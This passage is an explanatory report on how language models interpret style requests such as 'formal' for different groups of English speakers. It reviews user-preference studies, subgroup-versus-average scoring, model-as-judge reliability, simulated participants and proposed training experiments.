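| Trusted more | the standard assistant | no clear difference |
| Were more satisfied with | the standard assistant | no clear difference |
| Found less frustrating | the standard assistant | the standard assistant |
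| Felt more connected to | no clear difference | the slang assistant |
| Preferred overall | the standard assistant | no clear difference |

Most of these differences were small. The clearest was AAE speakers' overall preference for the standard assistant, which was close to medium-sized. Participants' comments were divided. One AAE speaker said the assistant's answers "felt more like me talking", while another said it sounded "like a joke and not natural". A queer participant enjoyed being called "diva", but others found the slang excessive or mocking.

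The two groups may differ because AAE is often a first language learned at home, while people usually pick up queer slang later. Basoah and colleagues suggest that a machine using AAE can seem to claim an identity it doesn't have. One participant disliked the idea especially if the programmer wasn't Black, an objection that improving the model's AAE grammar wouldn't address.

Critics of the standard can interpret the same result as a sign of prejudice. Some participants preferred the standard assistant because the other one didn't seem to speak "proper English", and Smith and colleagues want to challenge that belief. A developer who follows such preferences gives people what they ask for but may also reinforce the prejudice behind them. Overriding them seems worse, because the developer would then be deciding for AAE speakers how a machine should talk to them.

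The setting also favoured standard English. The questions were factual and written in standard English, participants never wrote in their own variety, and nobody had asked the assistant to use it. Setting similarly mattered to the 104 Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed. They tended to want standard English by default in formal settings, were more interested in AAE in casual ones, and wanted to choose for themselves.

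These preferences concern how an assistant talks, not how it edits a user's writing. People who don't want a chatbot to greet them in AAE may still object when it removes AAE from a message to their sister, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. An assistant could therefore reply in standard English by default but keep the user's variety when editing unless asked to change it. Vague requests are harder. "Make this more professional" could mean "put this in standard English" or "keep my English and tidy it up", and an editor who doesn't know the writer would have to ask which they meant.

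## How can a model's reading be checked against what different users meant?

Developers often compare models by having users vote on answers, as on Chatbot Arena. The votes show which answers people like, but not whether the model interpreted a word such as "formal" the way the user meant it.

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks for a formal letter and gets two. One is as formal as the tenant wanted but leaves out the request for a repair date, while the other includes the request but is much too stiff. The tenant votes for the stiff letter because it will get the boiler fixed. A developer who counts that vote as approval of the style would wrongly conclude that the tenant wanted the stiffer wording.

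### What an average hides

Overall scores also combine people who mean different things. Suppose 80% of an assistant's users belong to one group, and the model's reading of "formal" suits 85% of that group but only 40% of everyone else:

Overall share of users it suits = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 85% | 40% | 76% |
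| Another possible reading | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A developer who went by the overall score would choose the first reading, which fails 60% of the smaller group. An update could even make things worse for that group while raising the overall score. For example, if the figures moved to 90% for the larger group and 30% for the smaller one, the overall score would rise to 78%.

It is harder to say how far individuals differ from the average in practice. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which adjust the scores after every vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula. They conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

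Scarce data could explain much of this. Someone with 25 votes has seen each of the 20 models only two or three times. A model that the person prefers 60% of the time still has a 35% chance of losing at least two of three comparisons, so the personal rankings would differ a lot even if all 115 people had the same taste. The two methods also used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 comes from how each method handles them. To check how much scarce data matters, one could split each person's votes in half and see whether the halves produce similar rankings.

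There is some evidence of real differences between users. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted people's Elo scores from their topics and writing style with 35% less error than by assuming that everyone was average. But they tested the predictor on only 18 people, and chose its design by how well it did on those same people.

### A test that starts with the user's meaning

To find out whether a model reads "formal" as its users do, researchers need a record of what the users meant that doesn't depend on the model's answer. A sound test could go like this:

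1. Before seeing any output, participants show what they mean by "formal". They can bring a letter that they consider suitably formal, or choose between versions of one letter that differ in contractions, sentence length and other traits. A description in words is less reliable, because people often can't list the features they want.
2. The model rewrites the same set of drafts for everyone, with only the instruction "make this formal". It also rewrites each draft without a style instruction, which shows how much the word itself adds.
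3. The participants judge the results without knowing how each text was produced. They say whether each letter is formal in the way they meant and, as a separate question, whether they would send it. Some of the letters should match what other participants chose. If people like those just as much as letters that match their own choice, the differences in meaning hardly matter.
4. The researchers measure how much people in the same group disagree, and how often one person makes the same choice again a week later.
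5. They report the results for each group and each individual as well as the overall figure.

Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, tried something close to the first step. Ten people in Britain used sliders to adjust nine features of an answer, such as friendliness and complexity of vocabulary. They worked towards a combination they liked by changing one feature at a time and picking the best of three levels.

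The study is explicitly preliminary. Only 162 of about 600 choices remained after filtering, and ten people are too few to support its findings on how personality affects taste in style. The participants also chose the answer they liked best. A test of "formal" would have to ask which version they would call formal, since someone may know what a formal letter looks like and still dislike it.

Asking people twice shows how well any model could do. Suppose they choose between two versions and make the same choice on both occasions 80% of the time. If each choice reflects their settled view with probability q, and the slips are independent, then:

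q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80, so q ≈ 0.89

A model that interpreted every user correctly would therefore match only about 89% of the recorded choices. Without the repeat, researchers might mistake the other 11% for model errors.

Disagreement within groups could be large too. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of AI answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Members of the same group, such as women or conservatives, had an agreement score of only 0.33 to 0.44 on how toxic an answer was, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If ideas of formality vary as much, a model that knew a user's group would still often guess wrong.

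Reporting results for a small group requires recruiting enough of its members. In a random sample of 200 people, a group that makes up 20% of users would have about 40 members, and a result of 40% for that group would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With 200 members of the group, the margin falls to about 7 points. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) used 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States, chosen to fill 22 groups by age, ethnicity, politics and location. Even that sample would not be enough for the questions about Kenyan or Indian English, which need participants from Kenya and India.

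Individual results matter because a model with a group figure of 40% may suit 40% of the group every time and the rest never, or it may suit everyone 40% of the time. A saved setting would help only in the first case. Researchers can distinguish the two only by testing several drafts per person. They could also use each person's chosen version, instead of one they picked themselves, as the target for calculating steering error.

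### Does the word do what people expect?

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) ran the closest existing test in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*. Before checking what a style word did, they asked people what they expected it to do, such as whether asking for an "enthusiastic" article would make it more dishonest. Three annotators answered each question, and the researchers kept only the pairs of words on which all three agreed.

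Checking all of the roughly 27,000 possible pairs would have been expensive, so the researchers first looked inside two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for words that seemed to push the output in similar directions. This left 1,260 pairs. They then had the models write articles, letters and other texts with and without each style word, and GPT-4 judged which version had more of the pair's second trait.

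Llama's "enthusiastic" texts were more dishonest than its ordinary ones 97% of the time. In one example, an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope announced water vapour in the Martian atmosphere as a possible sign of life. "Playful" texts were more harmful 95% of the time. The average was 80% across a sample of the side effects that the method predicted for Llama, compared with 48% for pairs chosen without looking inside the model. A word with no effect would produce a figure close to 48%, since the judge was choosing between two texts.

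These percentages show how often a difference appeared, not how large it was. A playful article about wildlife photography that mentions "paparazzi vibes" may count as more unpleasant than a sober one, even if it bothers no reader. It seemed less common for a word to lack an expected effect, such as "thorough" not adding detail, than to have an unexpected one.

The unanimity rule also discards the pairs on which people disagree, which would be the most interesting ones for "formal". The test therefore finds only cases where a model departs from what everybody expects. A version for studying differences between users would keep each annotator's answers and compare the model with each of them.

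### How users test models themselves

Many people already test models informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all with technical backgrounds, and studied 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, videos and forums. In the survey, 82% had tested a model on their own prompts, and 86% had come across one that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often judged answers by correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their work (41%).

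The researchers conclude that people personalize both the request and the standard by which they judge the answer. They built an automatic version of this for programming tasks. A model rewrote each task to suit one of four invented users, and model judges compared the answers from that user's point of view. The table shows how often they preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model:

| Version of the task | Beginner | Advanced developer |
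|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 91% |
| Reworded without personal details | 6% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while the smaller model explained more, like a tutor. The original task didn't describe what a beginner needed, so the judges were comparing the models' defaults, and the smaller model's suited a beginner better. Once the task described those needs, GPT-5.1 could adapt to them.

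A test of how a model reads "formal" should keep the request as vague as users make it. If researchers add the details that users leave out, they will measure how well the model follows detailed instructions instead.

Human judges still need to confirm that the preferred model changes when tasks are personalized. Six graduate students agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original tasks, but the check on personalized tasks covered only eight comparisons and was inconclusive. The answers to those tasks were longer and harder to compare.

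### Why APM avoids asking whether an answer fits the user

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, address the related problem of testing whether a model can infer someone's preferred style from their earlier messages. They distrust the obvious method, which is to have another model judge how well an answer suits the user. To show why, they told a Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about anyone. The judge's average personalization score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10.

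Giving the judge a description of the user reduced the problem, but the pretence still more than doubled the score. A large model also scored higher for personalization than a very small one, although neither had any information about the user. The judge apparently gave higher scores for good writing and a familiar tone.

The APM benchmark (short for Arbitrary Preference Mapping) replaces the general question with ten narrow ones, such as how casual or how persuasive an answer is. It then links the way simulated users write to the style they prefer at random. In one run, users who write enthusiastically might want persuasive answers, and in the next they might want the reverse. The score for an answer is:

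Score = sum over the ten traits of (user's preference for the trait × judge's rating of the trait)

A preference is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the judge rates every answer as more casual than it is, this raises the score with users who want casual answers and lowers it equally with users who don't, so the error cancels out on average. A model that ignores the user gets an average score of zero, however biased the judge is. A model also can't score well by relying on stereotypes about which people like which styles.

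Spohn and colleagues report wins and losses against an ordinary answer. Converted to percentages, with ties left out, the results for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters are roughly:

| How the model adapted to the user | Personalized answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51% |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences | 54% |
| A classifier that had read two earlier prompts | 64% |
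| A classifier that had read four earlier prompts | 69% |
| Told the user's strongest preference | 74% |

More evidence about the user clearly helped. But even when the model was told the strongest preference, the ordinary answer won about a quarter of the time, partly because a short factual question leaves little room for style and partly because an ordinary answer sometimes matches a user's taste by chance.

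In real life, people who write formally may well want formal replies, and a good assistant would make use of that. Because the links are random, APM can't reward it for doing so. The cancellation guarantees only that a model with no knowledge of the user starts from zero. If the judge misunderstands "gentle", it can still favour the wrong method of adapting to people who want gentle answers. No real users took part, since a model wrote their messages and a model judged the answers.

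### Real participants and simulated ones

Simulated users would make such tests much cheaper. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could replace people in an experiment on style. Participants edited summaries of Wikipedia articles for either children watching television or busy managers. A system was meant to learn from the edits so that later summaries would need fewer changes.

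The edited versions for children differed considerably:

| | 30 human participants | GPT-4o as participant |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The difference in length partly explains the last row. The other two rows suggest that GPT-4o interpreted writing for children more extremely than people did, using simpler language and much more of it. The differences were smaller for managers.

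The two experiments also led to opposite conclusions. With simulated participants, the system's summaries improved after a single edited example, whether it copied from past examples or kept a list of inferred preferences. With human participants, copying from examples didn't significantly improve the summaries. The list of preferences seemed to help, but the people in that group had mostly just deleted sentences, so Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result. They conclude that learning from edits wasn't worth the extra computation.

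That conclusion is weaker than the contrast between the experiments. The human groups had only 8 to 13 members, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers had recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, although some of the 16 may simply have thought it was fine. (Looser rules for exclusion led to much the same conclusions.)

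The human results also show that edits are a poor record of what someone meant. People's ratings of how well a summary suited its audience correlated at only 0.37 with how little they changed it. A participant who leaves a stiff sentence alone because they are tired looks the same in the data as one who likes it. GPT-4o, by contrast, rewrote summaries that were already suitable when there was no separate step to check whether any change was needed.

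### When a model can stand in for human judges

Model judges do best when asked which of two texts has more of a clearly named trait. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 traits, including formality, and say which answer was better overall. When two models disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed 86% of the time about which had more of a given trait. In a small set of difficult cases, seven people also agreed more often on traits (93%) than on the better answer (58%).

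The 86% agreement applies only to clear cases. It excludes two unreliable models and counts a comparison only if each judge gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. This left about 22% of the comparisons in which the judges preferred different answers. When the judges read each pair only once, agreement was about 70%. Two models can also agree and both be wrong about how people see a text.

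Model judges agree with people more on some traits than on others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports agreement of 0.45 between model judges and human raters on verbosity but only 0.12 on deference. Jones and colleagues checked GPT-4 against three annotators on 200 examples. The annotators all gave the same answer on three-quarters of the examples, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97% of those. Easy comparisons are therefore fairly safe to leave to a model. Researchers would need to repeat this check for "formal" in each language, since model judges often missed the difference between Korean speech levels.

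Using model judges to predict what people like is riskier. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five model judges with people on 30 pairs of texts. Each pair had one text in plain prose and one with headings, lists or similar formatting. Four of the models chose the formatted text 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as people did. A developer who used the other four to choose a default style would give readers more formatting than they wanted.

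Models are weakest as substitutes for people when those people disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where one examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two, none of the models reproduced the minority reading. Choosing the model that agrees most with a human panel makes this worse, because that model will usually be one that follows the majority. The study tested legal grading rather than style, but in the example with two groups, such a judge would approve the reading that fails most of the smaller group.

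Telling a model whom to represent doesn't reliably solve this. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a test in which a Gemma model rated the safety of images from the viewpoint of a particular group, such as Asian women of a certain generation. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.23 with those of real members, compared with 0.02 when it was given no description of the group. A correlation of 0.23 is still far too low for the model to replace real members.

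Cao and colleagues kept each model's judgments of the 87 traits and used a set of reference choices to learn how much each trait should count. Average agreement with new reference choices rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. In a smaller comparison, 256 choices from each source of data were enough to improve all four models tested. For style, a model could measure formality, length and warmth, and a few hundred choices by Nigerian or British users could be used to estimate how much each trait matters to them. People would still have to check the results, since average agreement was only 72%.

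### Experiments that would separate the causes

A test of this kind shows whose idea of "formal" a model matches but not where the model got it. To find the cause, researchers have to train copies of a model that differ in one respect and then give each copy the same test. Some have done the training part, though with other outcomes in mind:

| What to vary | What to hold fixed | Closest attempt | What it measured |
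|---|---|---|---|
| The raters | Starting model, prompts, answers | Ali and colleagues | Toxicity and emotional awareness |
| The mix of language varieties in the training text | Topics, amount of text, post-training | Nayeem and Rafiei, who compared models but did not retrain any | American and British forms |
| The correction to the reward model | Starting model, preference data | Lamparth and colleagues, who penalized length | Length, confidence and accuracy |

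Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings on each side. Copies trained on ratings from liberals, White participants or women did 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better than their counterparts on the measures of toxicity or emotional awareness. Raters' backgrounds can therefore affect a finished model, at least on subjects where the groups disagree.

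However, the copies also learned from partly different examples, because about three people rated each answer and some answers had ratings from only one of the two groups. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) has the same problem. It compares models trained on PRISM data from either the full pool of raters or a more representative selection, but leaving out a rater also leaves out that person's conversations. A cleaner experiment would have both groups rate every answer. It would also train two copies on random halves of a single group, to show how much copies differ by chance.

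The training text is the most expensive cause to test, because researchers would have to pretrain a model from scratch at least twice. A small model would be enough for a first attempt. One copy could learn from mostly American English, and the other from a more even mix of American, British, Indian and Nigerian English. Both collections would need the same balance of letters, news and chat, or the researchers might mistake a difference in register for a difference in the variety of English. Both copies would then go through identical post-training.

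To test the influence of reward models, researchers could use the copies that Lamparth and colleagues have already trained with and without a length penalty. The remaining step is to ask each copy for formal letters and compare them with what people chose beforehand. If the copy trained without the penalty writes longer letters than any group of raters wanted, and the copy trained with it doesn't, the reward model is a likely source of the extra length.

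The copies should again be compared on what the word "formal" adds to an ordinary rewrite, not on their default style. If the raters are the cause, each copy's formal rewrites should most resemble the letters that its own raters' group picked out as formal. If the training text is the cause, the copies should differ even with the same raters and reward model.

The causes could also work together, so the most informative experiment would vary them all in one study. Testing every combination of two rater pools, two text collections and two versions of the reward model would take eight copies of the model, or sixteen if the researchers train each one twice to measure chance differences. They should compare odds as well as percentages because, under the formula from Dierking and colleagues, the same reward could raise a formal phrase's share from 50% to 73% in one copy but only from 74% to 89%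 in another.
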